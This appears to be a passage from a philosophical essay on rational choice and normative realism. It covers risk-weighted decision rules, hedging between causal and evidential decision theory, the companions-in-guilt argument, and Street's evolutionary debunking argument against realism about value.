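The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of caution that the standard axioms forbid. On her risk-weighted rule, an agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by some function of the probability of getting at least that much. Russell uses the square of the probability. Rita's worst outcome from the toss is 0, and she has a 1/2 chance of an improvement of 96, so the toss is worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 to her, and she keeps the sticker.

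To separate this rule from the square-root rule, suppose someone will toss another coin first. If it lands tails, Rita gets whatever she chose, either the sticker or the toss for the mug. If it lands heads, she gets the same prize whichever she chose. She has to choose before either coin is tossed.

| Shared prize | Rule | Toss for the mug | Keep the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Expected value | 24 | 16 |
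| Nothing | Expected square root | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nothing | Risk-weighted | 6 | 8 |
| A mug | Expected value | 72 | 64 |
| A mug | Expected square root | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| A mug | Risk-weighted | 54 | 48 |

Under the first two rules, the shared prize doesn't affect Rita's choice. Under the risk-weighted rule, she keeps the sticker when the shared prize is nothing and tosses for the mug when it's a mug. These choices violate the axiom of independence, under which an outcome common to both options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

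Buchak replaces independence with a weaker axiom. Roughly, it requires this kind of consistency only among gambles for which the possible situations fall in the same order from worst to best. If the shared prize changes from nothing to a mug, heads on the first coin goes from being one of Rita's worst situations to one of her best, so the weaker axiom doesn't apply. Buchak thinks a rational person may care about the whole spread of a gamble's outcomes, which includes the shared prize.

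Defenders of independence often reply that someone who violates it will make a series of choices that leaves her worse off for certain. DiGiovanni, discussing incomplete preferences, is suspicious of this style of argument. He says that a bad pattern across several choices doesn't show what is wrong with preferring one option to another in any single choice. So Rita can't settle the matter by appealing to the axioms, because people who disagree about risk also disagree about which axioms are right.

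### A year of torture

*Realism and Rationality* adapts an argument of Derek Parfit's against the view that Rita's question has no answer beyond what each rule recommends. A man near the end of his life receives an offer. If he accepts, he will certainly be tortured for a year, and in return he will have a one in a trillion chance of a trillion years of pleasure as intense as the torture, plus a lollipop. He cares only about having pleasure and avoiding pain.

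On average, the gamble brings him a year of pleasure plus one trillionth of a lollipop. The pleasure exactly balances the year of torture, so accepting has a slightly higher expected value than refusing. One adviser says he should therefore accept, but another says he shouldn't, because he is almost certain to suffer for a year and get nothing.

The two advisers seem to have a real disagreement, which they wouldn't have if "he should accept" just meant "accepting maximizes the expected satisfaction of his desires". The first adviser would then be saying, trivially, that what maximizes expected satisfaction maximizes expected satisfaction, and the second would be denying arithmetic that she can do as well as anyone. Saying that he should do whatever a winner would do doesn't help. If he accepts, he will win once in a trillion tries, and if we specify that we mean winning *on average*, the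 first adviser's claim becomes trivial again.

Someone who thinks that normative facts are natural facts could answer that the identity is a discovery and not a definition. "Water is H₂O" was never trivial, even though both terms refer to the same stuff. The advisers' dispute would then be real, but we would still need a way to resolve it. Chemists could analyze water, but nobody has explained what the corresponding analysis of "should" would be.

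Anti-realists have other answers. An expressivist can say that the first adviser favors accepting and the second opposes it. Their attitudes conflict because the man can't act on both. People can argue about such a conflict, and care a great deal about it, even if neither is wrong about any fact.

A commenter on *Realism and Rationality* gives a different account, in which "should" combines several things that usually coincide, including the speaker's approval and a claim about what will happen. He compares it to the word "north", which can mean the direction a compass points or the direction of the pole. The two are close enough over most of the Earth, but they differ in Greenland, so a traveler there has to say which she means. The devil's offer may be a similar case for "should". In a long run of ordinary gambles, the policy with the best average will also almost certainly leave a person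 best off, whereas accepting the devil's offer has the best average but almost certainly leaves the man worse off. According to this account, once the man knows both facts about the offer, he has nothing more to find out.

He still has to decide, and would naturally ask which of the two facts should guide him. I think this is good evidence that people who argue about risk aren't just reporting averages, but not that their question has an answer. An error theorist can agree with everything Parfit says about what the advisers mean and add that they are both wrong. Garfinkel, the post's author, admits that a normative concept's usefulness for making sense of a debate doesn't show that anything in the world corresponds to it.

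### One standard or several

Participants in the debates so far have mostly assumed that if there are facts about rational choice, one standard applies to every decision. *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism* (Spencer 2019) calls this view *monism*. Monists think that rational options are always rational because they maximize the same quantity, such as CDT's expected utility or EDT's. Pluralists think that the quantity can vary from one occasion to another.

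Spencer's argument against many forms of monism uses a predictor who tries to frustrate people. He has put $100 in one of two boxes, one white and one black, choosing the box he expects Nell *not* to point to, and has left the other empty. Nell gets the contents of whichever box she points to, and an extra $5 if she points with her right hand. The predictor has scanned only the half of her brain that controls the right side of her body, so he is right 90% of the time about people who point with their right hand, but only 50% about people who point with their left.

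Nell can expect 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 if she points with her right hand and $50 if she points with her left. Spencer thinks she should use her left hand, even though she would get $5 more by pointing to the same box with her right, no matter which box it is or where the money is.

Now suppose that Nell can no longer point to the black box. She can point to the white one with either hand, and using her right hand will get her $5 more than using her left, whatever the box contains. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, and Spencer is convinced that people should take the extra money in that problem. So Nell should now use her right hand.

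Removing the black box reverses the ranking of Nell's two ways of pointing to the white one. Most quantities don't behave like this. If Ann is taller than Bob, she is still taller after Carl leaves the room. Spencer shows that no quantity like height, on which a comparison of two things doesn't depend on what else is available, can yield both verdicts about Nell. The expected utilities of CDT and EDT are both of this type, as are the quantities in almost every proposed form of monism. A monist who accepts both verdicts has to find a quantity on which the value of pointing left depends on the other options.

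A monist can instead reject one of the verdicts, as a firm defender of EDT or CDT would. DiGiovanni would tell Spencer to look for the reasons behind the verdicts before building a theory on them. But the two verdicts seem to have different reasons. When both boxes are available, the predictor uses Nell's right-handed choice against her, and she can escape by changing hands. When only the white box is available, she may feel that all she can control is the extra $5.

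On Spencer's own view, the quantity that makes a choice rational on a given occasion is the best one that can guide the agent then. There would still be facts about which quantity that is, so pluralism is compatible with realism. Pluralism also differs from Permissivism about belief, because a pluralist can hold that each decision has exactly one rational answer. If pluralism is true, CDT and EDT might each be right about some cases, and anyone looking for the correct decision theory would need to look for what determines which standard applies.

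### Hedging between decision theories

A person who doesn't know which decision theory is correct still has to make decisions. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, takes up Nozick's observation that people's judgments about Newcomb's problem depend on the stakes. Suppose the opaque box contains the power to save a million children if the predictor expected you to leave the transparent box, which contains a stick of gum. MacAskill thinks it would clearly be wrong to take the gum. Now suppose the transparent box is certain to contain the power to save a million children, and the opaque box, if it contains anything, contains the power to save another million and a stick of gum. It now seems clearly wrong to leave the transparent box. Yet in both cases EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, and CDT recommends taking both.

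MacAskill's explanation is that people hedge because they are unsure which theory is right. He proposes that they multiply the value each theory gives an option by their confidence in that theory, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. To do this, they need to measure both theories' values on the same scale. He thinks this is easier than with rival moral theories, because CDT and EDT agree about all the ordinary decisions in which an act gives no evidence about anything it doesn't cause.

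In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, EDT favors taking one box by $979,000 and CDT favors taking both by $1,000. If the possible prize in the opaque box drops from $1,000,000 to $1,100, EDT still favors one box, but by only $78, while CDT still favors both by $1,000.

| Prize in the opaque box | EDT's margin for one box | CDT's margin for both boxes | Confidence in EDT needed to take one box |
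|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | About 0.1% |
| $1,100 | $78 | $1,000 | About 93% |

With the small prize, someone who is 90% confident in EDT and 10% confident in CDT weighs 0.9 × $78, or about $70, for taking one box against 0.1 × $1,000, or $100, for taking both. She therefore takes both boxes, though she thinks the correct theory very likely recommends taking one. With the large prize, even someone who is 99% confident in CDT should take one box.

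Hedging can also lead to a combination of choices that neither theory recommends. If you faced both of MacAskill's cases at once, EDT would recommend leaving both transparent boxes and CDT would recommend taking both. The hedger leaves the box with the gum and takes the box that would save the second million lives. Her position is like that of Schroeder's Amy, who took the safe envelope while knowing that another one contained more money.

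Nozick preferred a form of pluralism, on which each decision theory has some legitimate force even for people who have no doubts. MacAskill objects that this leaves the weights unexplained. Someone who hedges between theories weights each one by her confidence in it, but nothing seems to determine how much force each theory has in itself.

All of this assumes that a person can be confident in a decision theory. Garfinkel thinks that a committed anti-realist can't be uncertain about what she ought to do, because she believes there are no facts to be uncertain about. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli has suggested that how strongly someone favors an act could serve as a degree of confidence, though he agrees that this wouldn't strictly be normative uncertainty if expressivism were true. It isn't clear that such attitudes would obey the axioms of probability, as degrees of confidence should.

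Some anti-realists can more easily explain uncertainty about decision theories. If what a person ought to do depends on what she would endorse after reflection, she can be 90% confident that she would endorse EDT, and hedge in case she wouldn't. This wouldn't work for someone who would never settle on a theory.

Sensible hedging also does not show that there are normative facts. A detective can divide her confidence among three murder suspects even though the victim died of a heart attack. She needs to think there may have been a murderer, and she can be wrong about that.

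### The regress

A hedger can also be unsure how to hedge. Suppose that with the small prize she is 60% confident in EDT and 40% confident in CDT. By MacAskill's rule she should take both boxes, because 0.4 × $1,000 is far more than 0.6 × $78. Under a rival rule, she should follow whichever theory she finds most likely, so she should take one box. If she isn't sure which rule is right, she seems to need another rule for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that one too.

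Including the hedging rule among the theories Rita is unsure about needn't cause trouble by itself. The toss for the mug is worth 48 to her according to expected utility theory and 24 according to the risk-weighted rule. Suppose she divides her confidence equally among these two theories and the rule of averaging over all three. If the averaging rule values the toss at x, then x = (48 + 24 + x) / 3, so x is 36, which is also the average of 48 and 24. As Russell explains, averaging gives the same answer whether or not it counts itself. But this doesn't help someone choosing between averaging and following her favorite theory, because those rules give different answers.

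Averaging has another problem. Suppose Rita knows that either expected utility theory or the risk-weighted rule is correct, thinks each equally likely, and can ask an oracle which it is. Asking is free, and afterwards she will do what the correct theory recommends. It seems that she should ask. Russell shows that neither theory recommends it:

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
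| Toss for the mug | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle first | 40 | 22 | 31 |

If Rita asks, she has a 50% chance of getting the toss and a 50% chance of keeping the sticker. On either theory, a random mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two.

Russell considers a repair, in which Rita uses each theory to value only the situations in which that theory is correct. Asking is then worth half of 48, for the case where expected utility theory is right and she takes the toss, plus half of 32, for the case where the risk-weighted rule is right and she keeps the sticker. The total of 40 is higher than 36 and 32, so she asks. But Russell also finds that always wanting to learn which theory is correct is, in general, inconsistent with always wanting to learn ordinary facts. Both seem like things a rational person would want, so rules for hedging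 lead to the same kind of conflict that Elga found among the principles of causal decision theory.

A realist can stop the regress by saying that one rule for handling uncertainty applies to the hedger whether or not she believes in it. She might then be irrational for failing to follow a rule she had good reason to doubt. And if a rule can apply to her in that way, it isn't obvious why she needed to hedge. Perhaps CDT also applies to her whatever her doubts, and she should take both boxes. An anti-realist can say that the regress stops wherever she happens to stop asking and use a rule. That describes what people do, but it gives a hedger who is still asking no reason to stop at one rule rather than another.

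## The argument from facts about rationality to facts about value

A person can think that the believer in grue is irrational, and that CDT is the wrong decision theory, while denying that there are any facts about what people should value. Three of Wei Dai's six alternatives describe people like her. Defenders of the parity argument, which philosophers also call the companions-in-guilt argument, say that her position is unstable:

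1. If the standard objections to moral facts succeed, they also succeed against facts about what it is rational to believe or choose.
2. There are facts about what it is rational to believe or choose.
3. So the standard objections to moral facts fail.

The objections to moral facts are that they would be strange, that people persistently disagree about them, and that evolution explains people's moral opinions without assuming that such facts exist. Moral facts would be strange because they would be requirements that apply to people whatever those people want, and nobody knows how to detect such a requirement.

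Each objection can also be made against facts about rationality. If Omar ought to have been more confident that the coin was fair, no instrument detects that either. People who agree about every payoff in Newcomb's problem still disagree about what to do, just as people who agree about every detail of an abortion may disagree about whether it was wrong. Both subjects also have claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that bread will continue to nourish us and that agony is bad. Natural selection shaped people's expectations as well as their feelings toward their children.

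The first premise doesn't imply that the objections are weak, so someone who finds them convincing can accept the premise and conclude that there are no facts about rationality either. This is the last of Dai's alternatives.

Terence Cuneo defends a bolder version in his book *The Normative Web*. He argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what people have reason to believe. Since there are epistemic facts, he concludes, there are moral facts too. This conclusion is stronger than the claim that the objections to moral facts fail, because those objections could all fail even if there were no moral facts. Cuneo therefore needs the two kinds of fact to be so alike that epistemic facts can't exist without moral ones. He thinks they are, mainly because both would give people reasons that don't depend on what they want. He also thinks denying epistemic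 facts is unacceptable, because a person who denies them can't consistently claim that anyone has a reason to agree with her.

### Garfinkel's charge and Dai's reply

Ben Garfinkel makes a related complaint in *Realism and Rationality* about the LessWrong community. Its members often call themselves anti-realists, but many also seem to think that people ought to update by Bayes' rule and do whatever best fulfills their own preferences. They argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that some newer theory is correct. Garfinkel says that if there are no normative facts, no decision theory is correct, so an anti-realist who joins this debate is like an atheist with strong views on which god is the true one.

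He also notes that if there are no facts about what people should do, it doesn't follow that they should do what they want, or that they should do the opposite. Some writers make the first of these inferences when they argue that nothing in the universe determines what people should do, so people should just do what they want.

Dai replied in the comments that few people deny every kind of normative fact. He more often meets people who are realists about rationality and anti-realists, subjectivists or relativists about morality. One of his examples of a possible normative fact is that a certain prior is the right one for a Bayesian. A person can consistently believe in a fact like that and not in moral facts.

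Garfinkel explained that he had assumed the two went together because nearly all the standard arguments against moral realism also count against realism about rationality. Explaining how anyone could discover that people should fulfill their preferences is just as hard as explaining how anyone could discover that they should maximize everyone's happiness. So his charge depends on the first premise of the parity argument. The people Dai describes are consistent, but they still need an objection to moral facts that doesn't also apply to facts about rationality.

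### Directions to the bakery

They might say that facts about rationality don't require anyone to do or believe anything. "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left here" is true because of where the bakery is, and believing it doesn't commit anyone to strange facts. Perhaps "if you want accurate beliefs, update by Bayes' rule" is the same kind of statement.

A commenter under *Realism and Rationality* defended this view by separating two claims. The first is that being a Bayesian works better than other approaches for any goal that depends on understanding the world, at least with unlimited computing power. The second is that people should be Bayesians whatever their goals are. The commenter thought that many people in the community would defend the first claim and few the second, and that only the second requires normative facts. One way to test whether someone holds the second claim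 is to ask them whether a person whose only goal is to have false beliefs right now should still believe true things.

Garfinkel answered that people also accept a claim in between, that if you want to understand the world, you *should* be a Bayesian. Suppose someone says that you should be a Bayesian if you want to understand the world, because Bayesians converge on the truth given infinite experience. A critic could accept this theorem but recommend a more cautious rule, because people have finite lives and the rule lowers the chance of ending up badly wrong. The speaker would think the critic disagreed with her. If her recommendation only restated the theorem, the critic could not accept the theorem and question the recommendation.

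According to the commenter, the speaker has left out an empirical assumption, that methods with good long-run properties also work well for people with limited time. The critic is disputing that assumption, so they are still arguing about what works. The commenter gave a similar explanation for other advice that seems to go beyond the facts about what works. "If you want excitement, jump off a cliff without a parachute" sounds false even though the jump would be exciting, because listeners assume that the person also wants to live. And nobody who hears "if you want to get away with murder, plan carefully" thinks the speaker is recommending murder.

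The commenter seems to be right about cliffs and murders, and perhaps about the value of updating once a person has a prior, but advice about which prior to start with is different. Suppose two people want accurate beliefs about the first emerald of 2050. One is 90% confident that it will be green and the other is 90% confident that it will be blue. What would it mean to tell them, "if you want accurate beliefs, expect green"?

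It could mean that expecting green will turn out to be more accurate. That is an ordinary claim about emeralds, which people can check in 2050. But on this reading the best advice is always to be certain of whatever is true, so the advice picks out the beliefs that are correct in Schroeder's sense, not the ones that are rational.

It could instead mean that expecting green is *likely* to be more accurate. But each person, like Nora and Ben, expects their own forecast to be more accurate, so each can sincerely tell the other, "if you want accurate beliefs, do as I do." To say that one of them is giving better advice, we have to say whose probabilities to use. That would be a fact about the right prior, which the appeal to goals was supposed to avoid.

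Directions to a bakery work because both people can consult the same map. People choosing a prior don't yet have a shared way to check which choice would serve their goals. Advice about decision theories has a similar problem, since EDT and CDT calculate an option's expected monetary payoff differently. So the reply can defend a claim like "conditionalize", but it doesn't cover the claim that the believer in grue is irrational.

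Another commenter, an anti-realist, asked whether anyone has convincingly explained, without assuming induction, what aliens who reject induction are doing wrong. The commenter thinks realists too often choose examples that everyone already accepts. Universal agreement shows that a reason convinces people, but realists are supposed to believe in reasons that hold even for people who aren't convinced by them.

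The goal-based view also has trouble with ordinary beliefs. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* points out that people can have strong reasons to believe trivial things, such as how big a dust bunny is, even though knowing this has little or no value. And a false belief can serve the goal of believing truths. Suppose a donor will fund a historian's research for life if she comes to believe that the moon is hollow. She would end up with many more true beliefs, but the offer is no evidence that the moon is hollow, and most people would say she still has no good epistemic reason to believe it.

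Michael Hannon and Elise Woodard raise a similar puzzle in a manuscript whose abstract appears on PhilArchive. If people should follow epistemic norms because the norms are useful, why does it seem improper to break them when doing so would be more useful? They argue that the answer has to be social, as Dogramaci and Horowitz's was. That could explain why the historian's neighbors would object to her new belief. But shared standards can be useful without being correct, so this defense gives the parity argument little support.

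### Heathwood and Cowie on the differences

Chris Heathwood gives a different reason for treating moral and epistemic facts separately, based on G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore thought that however much someone knows about the natural world, she can still ask what is good. A student choosing between law and philosophy might know exactly how happy, rich and useful each career would make her, and still wonder which she should choose. Heathwood thinks that questions about belief don't stay open like this. If someone grants that her evidence makes it very likely that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, and then asks whether she has any reason to believe it, she seems confused. So facts about reasons for belief might just be facts about what is likely, which aren't strange. If moral facts can't be reduced in a similar way, the first premise is false.

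A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), gives two counterexamples to a simple version of the reduction, on which any fact that makes a claim more likely is a reason to believe it. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon make it more likely that he is the murderer, but they don't give Vladimir Putin, who has never heard of the suspect or the victim, a reason to believe that he is. Also, a claim's own truth makes it as likely as anything could, so the simple version would give everyone a decisive reason to believe every truth, including those for which nobody has any evidence.

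Heathwood could answer both by appealing only to what is likely given a person's evidence. But this depends on which probabilities determine what is likely. Phil and Maya, for example, read the same file and disagree about whether the mixed theory is likely. If "likely" means likely according to a person's own prior, then facts about likelihood are facts about her psychology plus some arithmetic. Those facts aren't strange, but they also make the believer in grue right about what she has reason to believe. If "likely" means likely according to the prior she *ought* to have, the reduction contains a normative fact.

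One way to resist the argument is to say, as Carnap once hoped, that logic determines the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and that this fact is no more normative than a fact about multiplication. The degree has proved very difficult to work out, and even if someone did so, a person could still ask why she should let it guide her.

Christopher Cowie thinks that the two premises of the parity argument are in tension. A defender of the second premise needs a reason to believe in facts about rationality despite the objections. Suppose her reason is that nobody can argue about anything without assuming such facts. People can argue about many things without assuming moral facts, so her reason doesn't support believing in them, and a skeptic can cite this as a relevant difference between the two kinds of fact.

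She has a reply if the skeptic thinks the objections are conclusive. A supposed proof that there are no ghosts because there are no invisible forces would also rule out magnetism. Magnets refute the proof, even though they are no evidence for ghosts. In the same way, facts about rationality could refute a supposed proof that there are no moral facts without being evidence for moral facts.

But few people think the strangeness of these facts is conclusive evidence against them. Suppose it divides the odds that each kind of fact exists by ten. Someone who began at 100 to 1 in favor of facts about rationality, because she can't see how to argue without them, ends up at 10 to 1. If she began at even odds on moral facts, she ends up at 1 to 10. She can reasonably accept one kind and doubt the other, even though the objection counts equally against both. To persuade her, the parity argument needs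 a further reason why she should have started out equally confident in both, which is again a question about priors.

### Olson's error theory about reasons

The error theorist Jonas Olson accepts the comparison but rejects the second premise. He thinks that claims about what people have reason to do or believe are all false if they mean more than that some standard or desire favors the action or belief. He can still say that the believer in grue violates standards of reasoning that most people accept, just as he can say that a bishop may not move along a row in chess. But he denies that any further fact requires her to follow those standards.

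The usual complaint is that this view undermines itself. Garfinkel quotes Derek Parfit's observation that nobody could have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, because the existence of those reasons would be a normative truth. Parfit allowed that this might not refute the skeptic. Olson can reply that his argument has true premises and that its conclusion follows from them, even if nobody has a reason, in the sense he rejects, to accept the argument. This reply is consistent, but it means that Olson can't point to any mistake made by someone who understands the argument and still doesn't accept it.

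David Enoch's defense of normative facts covers both belief and action, which would help with Cowie's problem. The student choosing between law and philosophy is trying to find the better choice, rather than waiting to see which she will pick. This assumes that there is a better choice, or at least that some answers are better than others. People can stop thinking about a particular question, but Enoch doubts that they can stop asking what to do, what to believe and what to care about. If he is right, everyone is committed to there being answers to these questions.

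It isn't clear that the commitment is evidence. A hiker lost in a canyon may have to assume there is a way out to keep looking, even if there isn't one. An anti-realist can also say that the student is looking for the career she would endorse after full reflection. That would explain why finding it feels like a discovery, without requiring any fact independent of her attitudes.

### Street's evolutionary argument

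*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) contains the most careful statement of the evolutionary objection. Street argues against the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including any we would hold after reflection.

Her first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to judge that they have stronger obligations to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. They could conceivably have judged the opposite, but creatures who took a threat to their lives as a reason to approach it would have died early and left few descendants.

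The influence was probably indirect. Street doubts that people inherit full judgments such as "one ought to repay kindness", which require language and reflection. They could inherit simpler tendencies, like a chimpanzee's apparent pull toward helping another that has groomed it, and these tendencies then shape their judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, their considered views about killing infants would presumably differ. Street admits that the evolutionary story is speculative and asks what follows if it is roughly right.

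The realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value, and Street thinks both possible answers fail.

Suppose first that there is no relation. Trusting our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are a vast number of possible sets of values, most of our value judgments would probably be false.

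A realist might object that people have been correcting their values for centuries by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal. But people can only test a value against their other values and ordinary facts. If all the values they started with were contaminated, they have been using contaminated values to assess other contaminated values.

Suppose instead that there is a relation, because selection favored ancestors who could recognize truths about value. Parfit suggested that human beings evolved to respond to reasons much as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that has to compete with the *adaptive link account*. On that account, ancestors who judged that they should care for their children had more surviving descendants simply because they cared for their children,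 whether or not the judgment was true.

She gives three reasons for preferring the adaptive link account. The first is that it explains the same judgments without needing any independent truths about value. The second is that it explains more clearly how the judgments helped. Noticing fires is obviously useful, because an animal that fails to notice one may burn to death. But truths about the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves are useless to most animals, and an organ for detecting them would waste energy. Since truths about value can't physically harm an animal, the realist has to explain why detecting them would help it survive.

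Her third reason is that the adaptive link account explains more. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, though many now think this is unjustified. The adaptive link account can explain the tendency, because favoring those who were likely to be relatives or to return favors would have helped our ancestors reproduce. The tracking account can explain it as recognition that outsiders matter less only if the realist accepts that they do. The tracking account also offers little explanation of why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, beyond the fact that it isn't one.

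Some realists hold that facts about value are natural facts. Our ancestors could then have tracked value in much the same way as they tracked predators. Street asks what makes one natural fact rather than another identical to goodness. On Peter Railton's account, for example, what is good for Ann is roughly what she would want herself to want if fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough, her good would change too, so Street doesn't count this as realism. If the identity is supposed to hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, Street thinks her dilemma arises again, this time about how evolution could have led people to the right identity.

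Street concludes that truths about value depend on people's attitudes. On this view, evolved creatures get many of these truths right because evolution shaped the attitudes on which the truths depend.

Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed. The Harvard handout denies that tracking and coincidence are the only possibilities. For instance, if survival really is good, selection would push creatures toward valuing something good without detecting its goodness. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism avoids Street's version of the dilemma by doing without tracking, but runs into another version. Garfinkel, who is quite sympathetic to realism, says he knows of no reply that truly succeeds.

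The realist's appeal to the goodness of survival is circular, because it assumes a truth about value to defend our knowledge of value. But the evolutionary defense of induction is circular too, so anyone who accepts that defense and rejects the realist's has to explain what is wrong with the realist's.

### Whether the argument extends to belief

Street's argument gives us less reason to doubt our expectations than our values. Selection favored ancestors who expected a leopard at the end of a trail of paw prints because there usually was a leopard there. But we can explain why parents value their children without saying whether children are valuable.

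The two cases do differ in this way, but the difference concerns truths about leopards. The claim that people *ought* to expect leopards where they see paw prints does no more to explain who survived than the claim that people ought to value their children. So Street's argument also threatens the claim about what people ought to expect.

In a later paper, Street accepts that her argument extends to reasons for belief and denies that any of these are attitude-independent either. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* reconstructs her case. She imagines a man who grants that the moon's lack of water makes intelligent life there unlikely. He doesn't treat this as a reason to believe there is none, because he counts only amusing considerations as reasons. He goes around saying that intelligent creatures live on the moon, but Street thinks he doesn't really believe it.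 In her view, a state of mind is a belief partly because the person takes evidence to count for or against it.

If Street is right, nobody can be badly wrong about whether evidence gives reasons for belief, because anyone who was wrong enough would no longer have beliefs. She infers that this norm depends on people's attitudes. A realist who rejects her account of belief has to explain how evolution led people to true opinions about reasons for belief, and so faces the original dilemma.

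The handout replies that the man could still be wrong about the philosophical claim. He might read the literature on reasons, weigh the arguments in the usual way and conclude that evidence never gives anyone a reason to believe anything. Since he would be treating arguments as bearing on whether that conclusion is true, he would believe it by Street's own account, and a realist can say that he is mistaken. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) also argues that neither side of her dilemma does realists much harm.

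Even if Street's account of belief is correct, it gives no grounds for criticizing a prior. The counterinductivist treats each loaf of bread that nourishes her as evidence about the next one. She differs from other people only in taking it as evidence that the next loaf won't nourish her. So she has beliefs, and on Street's view no attitude-independent fact makes her mistaken about what to expect. Street therefore treats odd priors and odd values alike, as Olson does, and both philosophers avoid the parity argument by rejecting its second premise.

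*Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* separates two lines of argument in Street's work. One depends on evolution, and the paper says that realists can answer it fairly easily. The other is the question of how people can justify relying on their most basic ways of thinking without using them. This question is much harder to answer and doesn't depend on evolution. It also applies to induction at least as plainly as to morality, so it supports the first premise of the parity argument better than the evolutionary history does.

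### Three coherent eccentrics

The counterinductivist is coherent and approves of her own method when she reflects on it. Philosophers have imagined people who are equally comfortable with very strange values.

Parfit described a man who cares about pain as much as anyone, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no odd beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that the agony will hurt. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, but Street has defended the man.

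Whether he can avoid criticism depends partly on what happens when Tuesday comes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) presents Street's discussion of one possibility, in which his indifference ends at midnight because the pain is no longer in the future, and he bitterly regrets the operation he has scheduled. Street points out that such a man is in conflict with himself, because his earlier selves would plot to make sure that his Tuesday self suffered.

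His preferences conflict over time, but at any given moment they may be consistent. Experience teaches him what agony is like, and he remembers it clearly by Wednesday, but he never lacked information. Reflection would change his mind only if he already gave some weight to what he will want on Tuesday.

Alternatively, his indifference might last all through Tuesday, so that he doesn't mind what he feels on the operating table. His earlier and later selves would then not conflict. But if he really doesn't mind the sensation, it is doubtful that he is suffering, and so doubtful that he has made a mistake. His preference therefore seems least irrational in the version of the case where he is most coherent.

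Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula is harder to excuse. He wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His aims fit together and he has all the relevant facts. Watching his victims gives him a more accurate idea of their pain, and he uses this to plan better. When he reflects on his values, he finds nothing he would like to change.

The counterinductivist seems to differ from Caligula in an important way. She wants accurate beliefs, but every day bread nourishes her when she expected it not to, so she keeps failing at something she is trying to do, whereas Caligula need not fail at anything he attempts. Someone who believes in facts about rationality but not about value could say that this difference is why she is mistaken and he isn't.

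As with the believer in grue, though, her failed predictions don't show that she was irrational to make them. Her critics want to fault her even before the first loaf, and they can't do that by appealing to coherence or reflection. If she is still mistaken, there is a fact about priors that a careful and consistent person could miss forever. Anyone who accepts such a fact can't reject moral facts merely because Caligula would never discover them. This seems to be the best reason to accept the first premise, but it applies only to people who are realists about priors as well as about consistency.

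Street draws a more worrying conclusion from Caligula. *Moral Lottery* (2011) quotes her as saying that if there is a fully independent truth about value, we are probably, like Caligula, among the unlucky ones who can't recognize it. She compares our situation to a lottery in which each possible set of values has a ticket and only one wins.

*Moral Lottery* replies that a lottery ticket is a bad bet because we know that every ticket has the same chance of winning, and nobody has shown that every possible moral system deserves similar odds. Giving them all the same odds would apply the principle of indifference, and we would first have to decide how to count moral systems. That is no easier than deciding whether to count cubes by edge length or by volume.

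So a realist can start out much more confident that cruelty is bad than that it is good, and Street's lottery gives her no reason to become less confident. But Caligula can also start out confident that cruelty is good. Each of them then expects their own moral opinions to be closer to the truth than the other's.

### From some moral fact to the right values

Huemer (2013), in *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, argues from rationality to value in a different way. He starts from a principle that he regards as a general truth about rationality. Suppose that knowing some claim was true would give you a reason to do something, and knowing it was false would give you no reason not to do it. Then if you have some reason to believe the claim, you have a reason, perhaps a very weak one, to do that thing. For example, if a man likes firing his gun in random directions in the woods, the mere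 chance that someone is there gives him a reason to stop.

Huemer applies the principle to torturing babies for fun. Knowing that it was objectively wrong would give us a reason not to do it, while knowing that it wasn't would give us no reason to do it. Moral realism is controversial, but nobody has conclusively refuted it, and if it is true, torturing babies is surely wrong. We therefore have at least some reason to think that it is wrong, and so some reason not to do it. Nothing in this argument depends on anyone's desires, interests or attitudes, so Huemer concludes that the reason doesn't either. There is then at least one objective moral reason, which is all he means by moral realism.

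Huemer aims the argument at people who accept facts about rationality but are unsure about moral ones. Olson would reject the principle from the start, since on that principle people have reasons regardless of what they want. Someone with a narrower view of rationality could say that a chance matters to a rational person only if it is a chance of something she cares about. On that view, the man in the woods has a reason to stop only if he cares about not shooting people, and Huemer's principle is a moral claim presented as a claim about rationality.

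Accepting the principle means applying it to terrible moral theories as well. If we knew that torturing babies was a duty, we would have a reason to do it, while knowing that it isn't a duty would not, by itself, give us a reason to refrain. So anyone with the slightest reason to believe in this duty has a tiny reason to torture babies. Huemer can fairly answer that we have far more reason to think torture is wrong, so the balance is overwhelmingly against it. But this answer depends on how probable the two moral claims are on our evidence, and Caligula assigns those probabilities differently. To say that Caligula has them wrong, Huemer needs a fact about which prior is right for moral claims.

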